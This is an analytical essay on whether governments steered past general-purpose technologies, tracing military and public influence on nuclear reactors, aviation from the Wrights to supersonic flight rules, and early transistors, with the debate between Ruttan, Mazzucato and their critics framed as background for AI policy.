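# How much governments steered past general-purpose technologies, and what that implies for AI

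## What it means for a government to steer a technology

In the twentieth century governments, above all the US military, paid for much of the early work on aircraft, semiconductors, computer networks and satellite navigation, and bought many of the first products. This is widely accepted, but people disagree about how much the money shaped the technologies. Some hold that public agencies decided what these technologies would become. Others hold that the agencies were early and generous customers for things firms would have made anyway, if a little later, and that the firms and their civilian customers settled the designs and found the uses. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI), because private companies pay for most of its development and governments want a say in its direction.

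Economists call these inventions general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in papers between 1989 and 1995 to describe a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving and getting cheaper, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Electric power and information technology are the usual examples. Vernon Ruttan's *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (2008) explains what their model implies for public money. Suppose a chipmaker improves its chips. Instrument makers can then design new products, which enlarge the market for chips. The larger market pays for better chips, which every other chip user gets as well. Each firm in this loop creates gains for others that it cannot charge for, so each invests less than would be best for all of them together. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg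 call the result "too little and too late". This is a good argument for subsidizing more and earlier investment, but it gives no reason to think that an official would choose a better chip than the chipmaker would.

### Rate and direction

A technology's direction is the set of designs, capabilities and uses it advances toward, and its rate is how fast it advances. A government steers a technology when it changes that direction from what it would otherwise have been. Paying for a technology or speeding it up doesn't count as steering unless its direction also changes.

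Civilian nuclear power shows the difference. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, for its first nuclear submarine. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both military and civilian nuclear work, chose the same type of reactor when it joined a Pennsylvania utility to build a power station at Shippingport. According to *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan 2006), seven prototype commercial plants were running by 1962, with different ways of cooling the fuel and slowing the neutrons. By the mid-1960s the experiments were over, and two light-water designs, one from Westinghouse and one from General Electric, had become the industry's standards.

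Federal money probably brought nuclear power stations sooner, which is an effect on rate. It may also have affected direction, since American utilities ended up with light-water reactors while Britain built gas-cooled ones and Canada built heavy-water ones. The Navy used light water in its submarines, which need a compact reactor. Power stations do not, so the Navy's needs and the utilities' probably did not match exactly. Still, the utilities had several designs to consider in 1962, and they might have settled on light water without the submarine. The Navy was also not trying to pick a design for power stations. An agency can change a technology's direction without meaning to, so such cases are only limited evidence that a government can steer a technology on purpose.

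### The tools

Governments have at least seven kinds of tool that could alter direction.

- An agency that funds research decides which of several lines of work gets laboratories, equipment and trained people.
- Through procurement, the purchase of goods and services, a government can give one design its first paying customers while rival designs are still looking for theirs.
- With a specification, the performance or design that a buyer demands of a product, an agency can get engineers to work on low weight or reliability before they work on price.
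- By writing or endorsing a technical standard, officials can make one way of connecting products the normal way, so that a firm that departs from it cuts itself off from everyone else's equipment.
- Patent and antitrust authorities can make a dominant company license its inventions or stay out of a market, which lets other firms try uses that the company would have neglected.
- A government that owns infrastructure, such as an airport or a satellite system, can decide who may use it, for what, and at what price.
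- A prohibition or an export control closes off a use or a market, and firms then have reason to move their engineers to products they can still sell.

Most of these tools can also change the rate, and agencies tend to use several at once. The US military combined purchases with a second-sourcing rule, which required a supplier to enable another firm to make the same part. The rule protected the military's supply, spread knowledge and brought new firms into the industry.

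Ruttan emphasizes procurement most because of the learning curve, which describes how unit cost falls as cumulative production grows. He argues that military orders moved young technologies down that curve quickly. By themselves, such orders affect the rate of development. They can also affect its direction when two designs compete, because only the design that gets the orders gets cheaper. A civilian buyer ten years later compares the prices at that time. The neglected design might have become even cheaper after the same number of orders, but nobody can know.

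### Two accounts of the same history

Ruttan came to his thesis late. An earlier book of his, from 2001, had covered many of the same industries without giving the military particular attention, and he later wrote that its role had been "sitting there in plain sight". In 2006 he took six technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. In each of them, he argued, commercial development would have come substantially later without military research and procurement, and in some it would have come much later or not at all. (He also doubted that private firms would supply the next such technology.)

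Nearly all of this is about rate. Ruttan writes, for example, that the change to commercial jets would have come "much more slowly" without military support. He also writes that the world's technological landscape would be "vastly different" without the military contribution, which sounds like a claim about direction. But apart from a few cases such as the reactor, he does not say which designs or uses we would have had instead.

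Even the claim about rate has critics. Jurgen Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book, found the research "too casual to support the conclusions drawn". Among other things, Brauer disputes Ruttan's tracing of interchangeable parts to US government armories. He points out that, by Ruttan's own account, two civilians brought in the key technology and Dutch shipbuilders had kept stores of interchangeable parts in the 1600s. This is a fair criticism of Ruttan's account of the method's origins, but it does less to weaken his claim that army orders made the method spread sooner, which is the part of the argument he most needs.

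Mariana Mazzucato goes further than Ruttan in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos that she later expanded into a book. She argues that the state paid for the most uncertain phase of research in computing, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology, when private investors were too risk-averse to do so. It often commissioned the later development too, and sometimes oversaw the commercialisation. None of these revolutions, she writes, "would have occurred without the leading role of the state". She made the claim about direction explicit in *Building the Entrepreneurial State* (2015), which argues that markets left to themselves are "blind" about the direction of technological change, and that governments have had to choose that direction as well as fund the work. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which uses the internet, satellite positioning,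 a touch screen and the voice assistant Siri, all of which had direct public funding.

Defenders of the market account do not deny the funding. Alberto Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, who directs a free-market institute in Milan, calls it uncontroversial that government intervention turns up everywhere in the history of modern capitalism. What Mazzucato has to show, in his view, is that agencies aimed at the results for which she gives them credit, and he thinks she never does. He sees the civilian benefits as unplanned spin-offs, products and methods that came out of military work because somebody outside the military found a use for them. He also objects that her evidence comes from a short and unusual stretch of history. Britain industrialised with a state that spent its money mainly on defense and on old war debts, and private companies built the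 first railways. (The railway example is less tidy than he makes it, since Congress gave large land grants to the lines that crossed the American West.)

Others have described what firms contributed. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, accepts that public money supported the early development of touch screens, semiconductors and hard drives, but objects to treating the invention of these parts as most of the innovation in a phone. Public funds paid for the discovery of giant magnetoresistance, a physical effect that allows a disk to hold far more data. IBM then had to build a hard drive that used the effect, and the physicist Richard Jones rates that work as highly as the discovery. Christopher Boudreaux bases a more general argument on the same distinction in *Mission Impossible*. He accepts that the state can help people invent things, but argues that an invention becomes an innovation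 only when someone can sell it for more than it costs to make. Firms can use profits and losses to decide whether to continue, he argues, while officials spending public money have no such signal. The economist Arthur Diamond adds, in Simison's (2020) profile of Mazzucato, *Economics Agitator*, that officials are not immersed in the details of a field as entrepreneurs are, and have little room for hunches or trial and error. Mazzucato replies that agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, have pursued such hunches long before any commercial use was in sight.

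Ruttan and Mingardi are less opposed than they look. Military orders may well have brought several technologies forward by years while firms still chose most of the designs and nearly all of the civilian uses. The main disagreement is between Mingardi and Mazzucato, and part of it is about intention. If nobody in the Pentagon foresaw the smartphone, Mingardi is right that nobody there chose it. But military choices could still have shaped the smartphone, just as the Navy's choices shaped the American power industry without the Navy foreseeing it.

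### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to keep these claims apart when one turns to a particular technology:

1. Who chose the goal?
2. Who paid, and who bought?
3. What happened where that government support was missing?
4. How long did the influence last?

The touch screen shows why it matters who chose the goal. Mazzucato counts FingerWorks' work on touch-sensitive surfaces among the public contributions to the iPhone because Wayne Westerman, who co-founded the company, had public support as a doctoral student at the University of Delaware. Part of that support was a National Science Foundation scholarship, which Mingardi notes goes to some 2,000 other people every year. A program that broad can fund a technology without anyone in it having chosen that technology, whereas an agency that writes a specification and waits for bids has chosen the goal itself, even if it spends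 the same amount.

Funding research and buying products also need separate treatment, because a government may fund most of the research in a field and buy little of the output, or the reverse. The useful measure of buying is the buyer share, the fraction of an industry's sales that goes to government. A firm that sells most of its output to one agency can hardly ignore that agency's specifications, but if the agency buys only two percent, the firm can ignore them, and the agency may have to accept whatever the firm designs for its other customers.

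Ruttan's chapter on the history of computing describes a direction that lasted only as long as military demand did. IBM built its 360 family of the mid-1960s for both military and commercial customers, and the design became the industry standard through the 1970s. Seymour Cray instead designed machines for defense work that were faster than any of IBM's at floating-point arithmetic, the kind of calculation that scientific simulations need. Cray's computers dominated that market while Cold War demand lasted, but afterwards he could not find a buyer for his newest machine. By contrast, the light-water reactor remained the American standard long after the Navy's decision, in an industry whose main customers were private utilities.

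The hardest of the four to establish is what happened where support was missing, since that requires working out what would have happened without the government's action. A critique published by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, uses the iPhone as an example. Public investment came before the iPhone but may not have caused it. Government spending in most Western democracies rose from about 10 percent of national income to more than 40 percent over the twentieth century, so, as Mingardi says, it would be surprising if none of the money had gone to work connected with an important invention. Mingardi also quotes the economic historian Price Fishback, who thinks that military support was plainly enough to produce the early internet technologies, but that "arguably it was not necessary". Evidence that an agency paid for a technology can show that the support was enough to produce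 it, but not whether the support was needed.

Mazzucato also acknowledges that economists lack indicators for "additionality", meaning whether a government is making things happen that would not have happened anyway. Public money can replace private money that would have been spent anyway, as the economist Scott Wallsten argued happened with a US program of research grants to small firms. It can also draw engineers away from other work, and the counterfactual includes whatever they would have built instead, though historians have no record of it. Ruttan concedes that the military programs were "inordinately expensive" and that in most cases nobody has worked out whether they were worth the cost even as defense.

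No one can observe how technology would have developed without the Pentagon, so the evidence has to come from imperfect comparisons. One is with a country whose government did less, but that country will differ in other ways, and its engineers could read American journals and buy American parts. Another is with the years after an agency stopped buying, but by then the technology is further down its learning curve and no longer needs the same help. A third is with rival designs that got no public money and failed, but the agency may have turned them down because they were worse.

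## Aviation: air mail, military aircraft, jets and the supersonic airliner

The airplane began as a private project. Wilbur and Orville Wright spent less than $1,000 from their bicycle business on the machine that flew at Kitty Hawk in December 1903. The War Department had backed a different inventor, giving $50,000 in 1898 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River for the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

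The Army turned the Wrights away in 1905. In December 1907 its Signal Corps asked for bids on a flying machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour, stay in the air for an hour and hold enough fuel for 125 miles. The price would rise or fall by 10 percent for each mile per hour above or below 40. Earlier that month, Wilbur Wright had told Army officers what his aircraft could do, and they set requirements that roughly matched. When the Wrights passed the speed trial in 1909 at about 42.5 miles an hour, the Army paid them $30,000, including a $5,000 bonus, and became the first customer for a design it had done nothing to choose.

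From 1908 to 1913 the United States spent less than $500,000 on military aviation, while France and Germany spent more than $20 million each. By 1914 European aircraft were well ahead of American ones. Military orders are probably part of the reason, but the Wrights were also suing their American competitors over patents, which may also have contributed to the gap.

### NACA and the engine cowling

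Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, in a clause of a naval spending bill. Ruttan recounts in *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (2005) that officers, scientists and manufacturers had worried for some time about Europe's lead in research, and that the war in Europe got them to agree on a remedy. In one of its first successes, the committee persuaded the manufacturers in 1917 to pool their patents, which ended the patent lawsuits.

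NACA's engineers at Langley Field in Virginia built wind tunnels that few manufacturers could have afforded, measured how wings, propellers and engines behaved in them, and published the results. NACA did not design or sell aircraft itself. Its engineers tested families of wing sections, for instance, and a designer could then look up a section's lift and drag instead of guessing. Each section had a four-digit code for its shape. Douglas used number 2215 at the root of the DC-3's wing. The first digit means that the section's center line rises by at most 2 percent of the distance from the front edge to the back. The second means that this peak is 20 percent of the way back, and the last two mean that the wing's thickness is 15 percent of the front-to-back distance.

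The engine cowling is the best-known example of the committee's work. Many American aircraft of the late 1920s had radial engines, whose cylinders stick out around the crankshaft like the spokes of a wheel so that the passing air can cool them. Bare cylinders cause a lot of drag, but engineers expected a cover to overheat the engine. The Navy asked NACA to look into the problem in 1926. A year later Fred Weick's group at Langley had a tunnel 20 feet across, big enough for a full-sized engine and fuselage with the propeller turning. They tried about ten covers, some of which hid only part of the cylinders. The best enclosed the whole engine and had an inner shape that pushed air past the hottest parts, so that it cooled the engine about as well as no cover at all. According to Ruttan, the tunnel tests predicted 60 percent less drag and 14 percent more speed, and a Lockheed Air Express with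 the new cowling confirmed them by setting a record for crossing the country. (That was in 1929; Ruttan's date of 1939 is a slip.)

The two percentages measure different things. The power an aircraft needs is roughly proportional to its drag coefficient, a measure of how much its shape resists the air, times the cube of its speed. A plane that flies 14 percent faster on the same engine must therefore have cut its drag coefficient by a factor of 1.14³, or about 1.48, a reduction of about a third. The larger figure applied only to the engine and the body behind it. The reduction for the whole plane was smaller because the cowling did not reduce the drag of the wings and tail.

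Firms might have found the cowling without NACA, but a manufacturer had little reason to build a giant wind tunnel for results that competitors could copy just by looking at its aircraft. Hubert Townend of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which was also public, developed a narrower ring with some of the same effect at almost the same time, and several American manufacturers used it. NACA affected the rate of progress by bringing forward, at low cost, an improvement that everybody wanted. Its engineers went on to test and improve every American airplane and aircraft engine that served in the Second World War.

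The Navy's influence on aircraft engines looks more like steering. In the early 1920s Wright Aeronautical, a leading supplier, made liquid-cooled engines. The Navy preferred air-cooled radials, which weighed less and had no radiator to leak at sea, and it had been paying a small company run by Charles Lawrance to develop one. When Wright showed little interest, the Navy made clear that it would stop buying the liquid-cooled engines, and in 1923 Wright bought Lawrance's company. The resulting Whirlwind engine powered Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927, and radials powered nearly all large American airliners until the jet. Airlines liked radials for much the same reasons as the Navy, so they might have adopted them anyway. But the Navy did use its orders to move Wright from one design to another, and Wright's civilian customers got the new design too.

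### Air mail and the DC-3

The Post Office flew mail with its own pilots from 1918. Under the Kelly Act of 1925 it began to hand the routes to private contractors, who at first could receive up to 80 percent of the postage. A year later Congress based the payment on weight instead, which made mail more lucrative than passengers. Boeing won the route from Chicago to San Francisco with a bid of $1.50 a pound for the first 1,000 miles and 15 cents for each further 100. Over roughly 1,900 miles, 170 pounds of mail therefore earned about $485, while a passenger of the same weight paid $200. Boeing's plane for the route, the 40A, carried 1,200 pounds of mail and had a small cabin for two passengers.

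Walter Brown, Herbert Hoover's postmaster general, wanted fewer and larger airlines that could eventually support themselves on passenger fares. The McNary-Watres Act of 1930 helped him by changing how the Post Office paid for air mail. Airlines now received up to $1.25 a mile for the space they set aside for mail, even if the mail didn't fill it. Larger aircraft could offer more space, and once an airline's mail payment was set, it could earn more only by selling seats. Brown also paid extra for aircraft with several engines, radio and room for passengers, and he arranged for a few large companies to get most of the contracts.

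One of those companies was TWA, which by 1932 needed to replace its old three-engined planes. It could not get Boeing's new 247, an all-metal aircraft for ten passengers, because Boeing had promised the first 60 to United, which belonged to the same holding company. TWA instead asked other manufacturers for an all-metal plane with three engines, at least 12 seats and a range of 1,080 miles that could take off from any airport TWA used with one engine out. Douglas offered to meet these requirements with two engines. Its DC-1 first flew in 1933, and the DC-2 entered service in 1934. American Airlines then asked for a wider version with sleeping berths, which became the DC-3 and first flew in December 1935. With 21 seats, the daytime version could make money from passengers alone.

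The mail law influenced these planes only indirectly. Brown's contracts had created airlines big enough to order fleets and had given them a reason to want passenger seats. Both the 247 and the DC-1 date from the years when the Act was in force. But TWA, not a government official, wrote the specification for the DC-1, and even TWA asked for three engines and got two. By the time American ordered the DC-3, the Act was no longer in force. Franklin Roosevelt had canceled the contracts in February 1934 over charges of collusion, and Congress had brought back competitive bidding with lower mail pay. The lower pay may have done as much as the earlier subsidy to make American want a plane that could cover its costs from fares alone.

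European governments also supported their airlines, often more generously, yet Britain's Imperial Airways was still flying large, slow biplanes when the DC-2 appeared, and the Dutch airline KLM bought its new aircraft from Douglas. Subsidies alone were evidently not enough to produce an aircraft like the DC-2. The way the Post Office paid airlines, America's long distances and the competition between several big airlines probably all mattered. The 1930 law seems to have moved airlines from mail planes to passenger planes some years earlier than they would otherwise have moved, but the airlines and Douglas decided what a passenger plane would be.

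Military demand mattered less to the DC-3's development than the production figures suggest. Douglas had built 10,926 DC-3s when production stopped at the end of the war, and by Ruttan's count 10,123 of them, or 93 percent, went to the military. Nearly all of those orders came after the airlines had accepted the design. The orders made the plane plentiful, and airlines around the world relied on cheap surplus transports well into the 1960s. Ruttan leaves open whether the airlines would have had such a mature propeller aircraft before the war without military demand.

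### The jet engine

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it, and uses the hot exhaust to drive the compressor and push the aircraft forward. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on one in 1930. The Air Ministry showed no interest, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the renewal fee. He then formed a company with private investors and ran an engine in April 1937. In Germany, the physicist Hans von Ohain took a similar idea to the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, who paid for the work himself. Heinkel's jet flew in August 1939 and Whittle's in May 1941.

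Whittle was in the military, but von Ohain worked for a private manufacturer, and neither started with a military contract. Ruttan's description of them as leaders of a small group of military aircraft engineers is therefore only partly accurate. This history also fits badly with Mazzucato's view that the state takes on the most uncertain phase of research because private investors will not. Private investors took the risk in the jet's first years, when the British ministry would not. Governments got involved once there was an engine to see, and they paid for nearly everything after the war began.

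The United States had superb public wind tunnels but took its first jet engine design from Britain. Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards had studied jet propulsion for the Army in 1923 and calculated that at 250 miles an hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as an engine with a propeller. He was right about that speed, but jets become efficient at speeds and altitudes that no aircraft of 1923 could reach. NACA's engineers spent most of the next fifteen years improving propeller aircraft, which was what both the military and the manufacturers wanted. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army's air arm, learned how far the British had advanced with jets when he visited in April 1941. He arranged for Whittle's engine design to go to General Electric, which had built turbine-driven superchargers for the Army since the First World War. Bell's XP-59A, the first American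 jet, flew in October 1942 on engines that General Electric had developed from Whittle's design.

After the war, air force money mattered far more. Early military jets used so much fuel, and needed new engines so often, that they would have bankrupted an airline, but air forces accepted this because they needed speed. By Ruttan's account, jet engines took more than a decade of use and repair to become efficient enough for American airlines. The Air Force paid Pratt & Whitney to develop the J57 engine for the B-52 bomber, and a civilian version powered the first Boeing 707s and Douglas DC-8s. British, French and Soviet jet airliners of the 1950s also used engines with military origins. There is therefore no country to compare with, and nobody can say how long airlines would have waited for a jet engine if they alone had paid for its development.

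### The tanker and the airliner

Boeing's 707 is the usual example of a military spin-off in aviation. In Ruttan's account, Boeing's engineers considered a jet airliner in the late 1940s but doubted that early sales could repay its development cost. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel B-52s in flight then solved the problem. Ruttan also agrees with Barry Bluestone and colleagues that no part of the aircraft industry, including the commercial part, could exist without public research money or public purchases.

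Boeing decided to build its jet prototype before Strategic Air Command asked for jet tankers. The company made that decision in 1952 and spent $16 million of its own money with no guarantee of a sale, the Air Force historian Robert Marcell writes in *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135*. Boeing designed the aircraft, the 367-80 or Dash 80, to lead to both a tanker and an airliner. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command asked for 200 jet tankers in November 1953. His existing propeller tanker was so slow that a jet had to descend to meet it, and the two planes then dived together to gain speed during refueling. The Air Force announced a formal requirement in May 1954, and the Dash 80 first flew on July 15, during the competition.

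The Air Force needed tankers urgently and ordered 29 of Boeing's aircraft as a stopgap before it had picked a winner. That autumn its evaluators found that Lockheed's design best met the written specification. But Lockheed's tanker existed only on paper, and LeMay did not want to train crews and stock parts for two kinds of tanker, so the Air Force chose as its standard tanker the plane Boeing had already decided to build. It flew as the KC-135 in August 1956, and Boeing delivered 732 by 1965.

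Boeing chose to spend the $16 million on a prototype, but the Treasury probably bore a good part of the cost. Boeing had earned its profits mostly from bombers. During the Korean War, combined corporate taxes also took up to 82 cents of each additional dollar of profit. If all of the $16 million would otherwise have been taxed at that top rate, the prototype cost Boeing's shareholders less than $3 million.

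The tanker and the airliner look alike, but they shared only about a fifth of their parts. The Dash 80's body was 132 inches wide and the KC-135's was 144. Boeing widened the 707's to 148 after airlines compared it with Douglas's planned DC-8 and wanted six seats in a row. Boeing did carry over the basic wing, the engine family and a good deal of flight testing, and the Air Force let it build both aircraft at the same plant in Renton, near Seattle. The layout also had military roots. Boeing's B-47 bomber, which flew in 1947, had engines in pods below a swept-back wing, partly because of German research on swept wings that Boeing's engineers had seen in 1945. Most large airliners still have this layout. That may show the military's influence on direction, but airlines also want it because the pods keep an engine fire away from the wing and let mechanics reach the engine easily.

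In *Eisenhower versus the Spin-off Story*, Eugene Gholz (2011) concludes that being a military contractor did not give a firm a head start in commercial markets. He compares the 707 with the jets that two other large military contractors were developing at the time, Douglas's DC-8 and Convair's 880 and 990, using company archives, interviews with retired executives and the trade press of the period. President Eisenhower had warned in 1961 that the military-industrial complex might come to dominate American research. Gholz thinks Eisenhower was broadly right that the military effort had costs for commercial firms, but that military spending stayed low enough for commercial aviation to do well alongside it.

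Military work did not guarantee airliner sales. Pan American ordered 20 Boeing 707s in October 1955 and, on the same day, 25 DC-8s, which Douglas was developing without a tanker contract and had not yet built. Convair made bombers, fighters and missiles for the Air Force, and the engine of its 880 airliner came from a bomber program. It sold only 102 jetliners across two models and lost more than $400 million on them. Military demand could also delay airliner production. In 1966 the Vietnam War diverted engines and skilled workers that Douglas needed for its airliners. Deliveries fell behind, the company ran short of cash, and in 1967 it merged with McDonnell, a maker of fighters.

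This is good evidence against the idea that a military contract gave a firm an advantage over its competitors. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because all three companies in the comparison could buy a jet engine that the Air Force had paid to develop, so we can't tell from them what airliners would have been like without it. Gholz and Ruttan could therefore both be partly right. The tanker may have given Boeing little advantage over Douglas, which didn't have one, while the military engine programs may have helped both companies a great deal.

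Britain's first jet airliner, by contrast, did not build on a tanker or bomber. A wartime committee under Lord Brabazon drew up a list of civil aircraft for after the war, including a jet, and the Ministry of Supply ordered prototypes. De Havilland's Comet flew in July 1949 and carried its first paying passengers in May 1952, more than six years before the 707 did. Its engine, the Ghost, also powered a fighter. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal failed from fatigue. The redesigned Comet 4 carried passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the 707, but the 707 was faster and held far more people, and airlines bought it instead.

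So a jet airliner did not need an airframe built for the military. Having one may have helped Boeing offer a large jet airliner by 1958, although the DC-8 followed only eleven months later. Without the KC-135, American airlines would probably have flown similar jets at about the same time, but bought more of them from Douglas.

Ruttan's second example is the Boeing 747. In 1965 Boeing lost an Air Force competition for a giant transport to Lockheed, and Ruttan says it based the airliner on its losing design. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's engineering, denied this, and the military proposal does look different, with its wing on top so that trucks could drive into a low cargo hold. The military contribution to the engines is clearer. For the same competition, the Air Force had paid General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to work on turbofans that save fuel by sending most of their air around the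 hot core, and Pratt & Whitney drew on that experience for the 747's engine. Ruttan writes that by the early 1970s military work was no longer a dynamic source of new technology for airliners. But in the early 1990s the Air Force and NASA, which had absorbed NACA in 1958, were still spending more than $1 billion a year on research for large commercial aircraft.

### The supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the British, French and American governments tried to steer civil aviation toward supersonic flight. Britain and France signed a treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde, at an estimated development cost of £150 million to £170 million. President Kennedy announced an American program the following June, in which the government would pay about three-quarters of the cost. Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel. It put the 747's cockpit above the main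 deck partly so that airlines could load freight through the nose once their passengers had moved to faster planes.

Boeing won the American supersonic contract at the end of 1966 with a design to carry up to 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. The design's movable wings proved too heavy, so Boeing started again with fixed ones. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end funding, after the program had spent about $1 billion and before Boeing had finished a prototype. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise at airports, possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and the sonic boom. Airlines had reserved more than 100 of the aircraft, but neither they nor Boeing offered to continue the program at their own expense.

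Concorde lasted because the British and French governments had made it hard to stop. Their treaty had no withdrawal clause, and when a new British government wanted to leave in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages. Development cost more than £1 billion in the end, partly because of inflation. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy the plane in January 1973, and other airlines followed. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France, both state-owned at the time. A Concorde carried about 100 people across the Atlantic, and a 747 could carry several times as many on roughly the same amount of fuel.

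The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land also dates from 1973. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves along its length, which merge on the way down into two sudden jumps in pressure. People on the ground hear these as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. To test public tolerance of the booms, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets fly supersonically over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months in 1964. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. The FAA explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that when it wrote the 1973 rule, researchers had not been able to identify an acceptable level of boom. It therefore prohibited civil flight above the speed of sound, except with special permission.

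The order of events suggests that economics did more than the ban to close this path, since Congress, Pan American and TWA had all given up before the rule took effect. This isn't conclusive, because the FAA had proposed a ban in 1970 and they could all see it coming. Concorde's record over the Atlantic is better evidence. No overland ban applied there, and the route had more rich, hurried travelers than almost any other, yet the only airlines that bought the plane were two owned by the governments paying for it. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 is weaker evidence. Aeroflot flew it over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, with no ban to stop it, but carried passengers for only seven months in 1977 and 1978. The aircraft was so unreliable that little can be inferred about demand.

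Richard Nelson, an economist who had earlier studied the American program, also attributes the outcome mainly to the market in *High-Technology Policies* (1984), a monograph for the American Enterprise Institute. He argues that planners could easily have underestimated how much the public would like the smoothness of the first passenger jets, and just as easily overestimated what people would pay to fly faster than sound. Higher fuel prices after 1973 hurt the supersonic airliner and helped Airbus, the European maker of wide-bodied jets.

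The ban probably had more effect on what came later. It closed New York to Los Angeles and every route like it, which shrank the market for any successor to Concorde. It also limited speed rather than noise. The FAA had written in 1973 that it did not mean to prohibit speed as such, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the surface. But a manufacturer that achieved this could not have sold the aircraft for overland routes without a change in the law. A limit on noise would have given engineers a target. The agency proposed noise limits for takeoff and landing in 1990 but withdrew them in 1994. It is hard to know how many quiet designs this discouraged, since firms leave little trace of projects they never started. Much of the money for quiet supersonic flight came from NASA, whose experimental X-59 first flew in October 2025.

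President Trump ordered the FAA on June 6, 2025 to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. The order gave the agency 180 days to repeal the ban and 18 months to propose permanent noise standards, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*. The first deadline passed in December 2025 without a repeal. On July 2, 2026, the FAA proposed allowing these flights if the operator showed that the boom at the surface would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Manufacturers would decide how to meet the limit.

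The proposal was still pending in late August, after the comment period had closed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Meanwhile, the House passed a bill to the same effect in March (Office of Representative Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026), and a Senate committee approved it in July. Critics object that the FAA's proposal limits the boom's pressure rather than how loud it seems to people. If the agency later switches to a measure of loudness, aircraft that met the first rule could fail the second (Aero Corner, *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*).

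Manufacturers are already designing for the new rule. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, plans to fly its Overture airliner over land at a speed and height where warmer air below bends the shock waves back up before they reach the ground. This works only at speeds slightly above that of sound, so the plane would save less time over land than over the ocean. Boom would still have to find enough airlines whose passengers will pay for the extra fuel, which Concorde's makers never did.

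## Transistors and integrated circuits, 1947 to 1968

In 1962, by the usual estimate, the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold. No airliner manufacturer ever depended so heavily on one customer. If a government can determine how a technology develops by buying it, the effect should be visible in integrated circuits.

A transistor is a small device made from a semiconductor, a material such as silicon or germanium whose conductivity engineers can control. A weak signal at one point controls a much stronger current between two others, so a transistor can amplify signals or act as a switch. Vacuum tubes did these jobs earlier, but they were bulky, ran hot and often burned out. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors, the other parts of a circuit and the connections between them in a single piece of semiconductor.

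### Bell Labs and the transistor

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor with its own money at the end of 1947. Its research director, Mervin Kelly, had realized by the late 1930s that mechanical relays would be unable to switch the growing number of calls, and he had started a program of basic research on solids to find something better. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the industry, reports that several histories found no evidence that potential military demand did much to prompt the invention. AT&T's own demand was large enough to justify the research.

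Bell's physicists did build on government-funded wartime radar research, though, and the Army Signal Corps was paying a group at Purdue University to study germanium. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) describes a private demonstration that Bell gave to military researchers in June 1948. William Shockley, who led Bell's transistor team, asked Harold Zahl of the Signal Corps whether the Purdue group had already found the same effect and the military had kept it secret. Zahl said no, but he thought the group was probably only six months away. If he was right, Army-funded research would have produced a transistor by about the end of 1948 without Bell.

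Bell's managers gave the demonstration partly to find out whether the military would classify the device, which could have kept it out of civilian products. The officers did not demand classification. A secrecy order then might have changed the direction of electronics more than anything the military paid for in the next ten years.

### Production lines and the move to silicon

The early transistors were unreliable and hard to make in quantity. The armed services had good reason to help, since a 1952 study found that vacuum tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. By 1953 the Department of Defense was paying for pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA, and it helped pay for a large transistor plant in Pennsylvania. In 1956 the Signal Corps committed another $14 million to improving production methods.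 The government paid for the engineering, and the twelve companies in the program paid for their own equipment and floor space.

The military also paid to spread know-how. In September 1951, Bell held a meeting on the transistor for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. The military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings. By the late 1950s, federal money covered nearly a quarter of the industry's research and development.

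The government was a large but not dominant customer. It bought 38 percent of American semiconductors by value in 1955 and 48 percent in 1960, the highest share in Slomovic's figures. It paid about twice as much per device as civilian customers did, so its share of devices by number was smaller.

The choice of material is the best evidence that these purchases affected the direction of the technology. Most early transistors used germanium, which was easier to purify than silicon and worked at higher frequencies at room temperature. But germanium devices work only in a narrow temperature range, and the electronics in missiles and fast aircraft can get very hot. Texas Instruments set out to be the first to sell the military a silicon transistor, succeeded in 1954, and had no competitor for three years. A silicon transistor cost $23.95 in 1954 and a germanium one $3.56, according to *The Integrated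 Circuit*, an online history from History of Computer Communications. Makers of home radios had little reason to pay almost seven times as much for heat resistance they didn't need.

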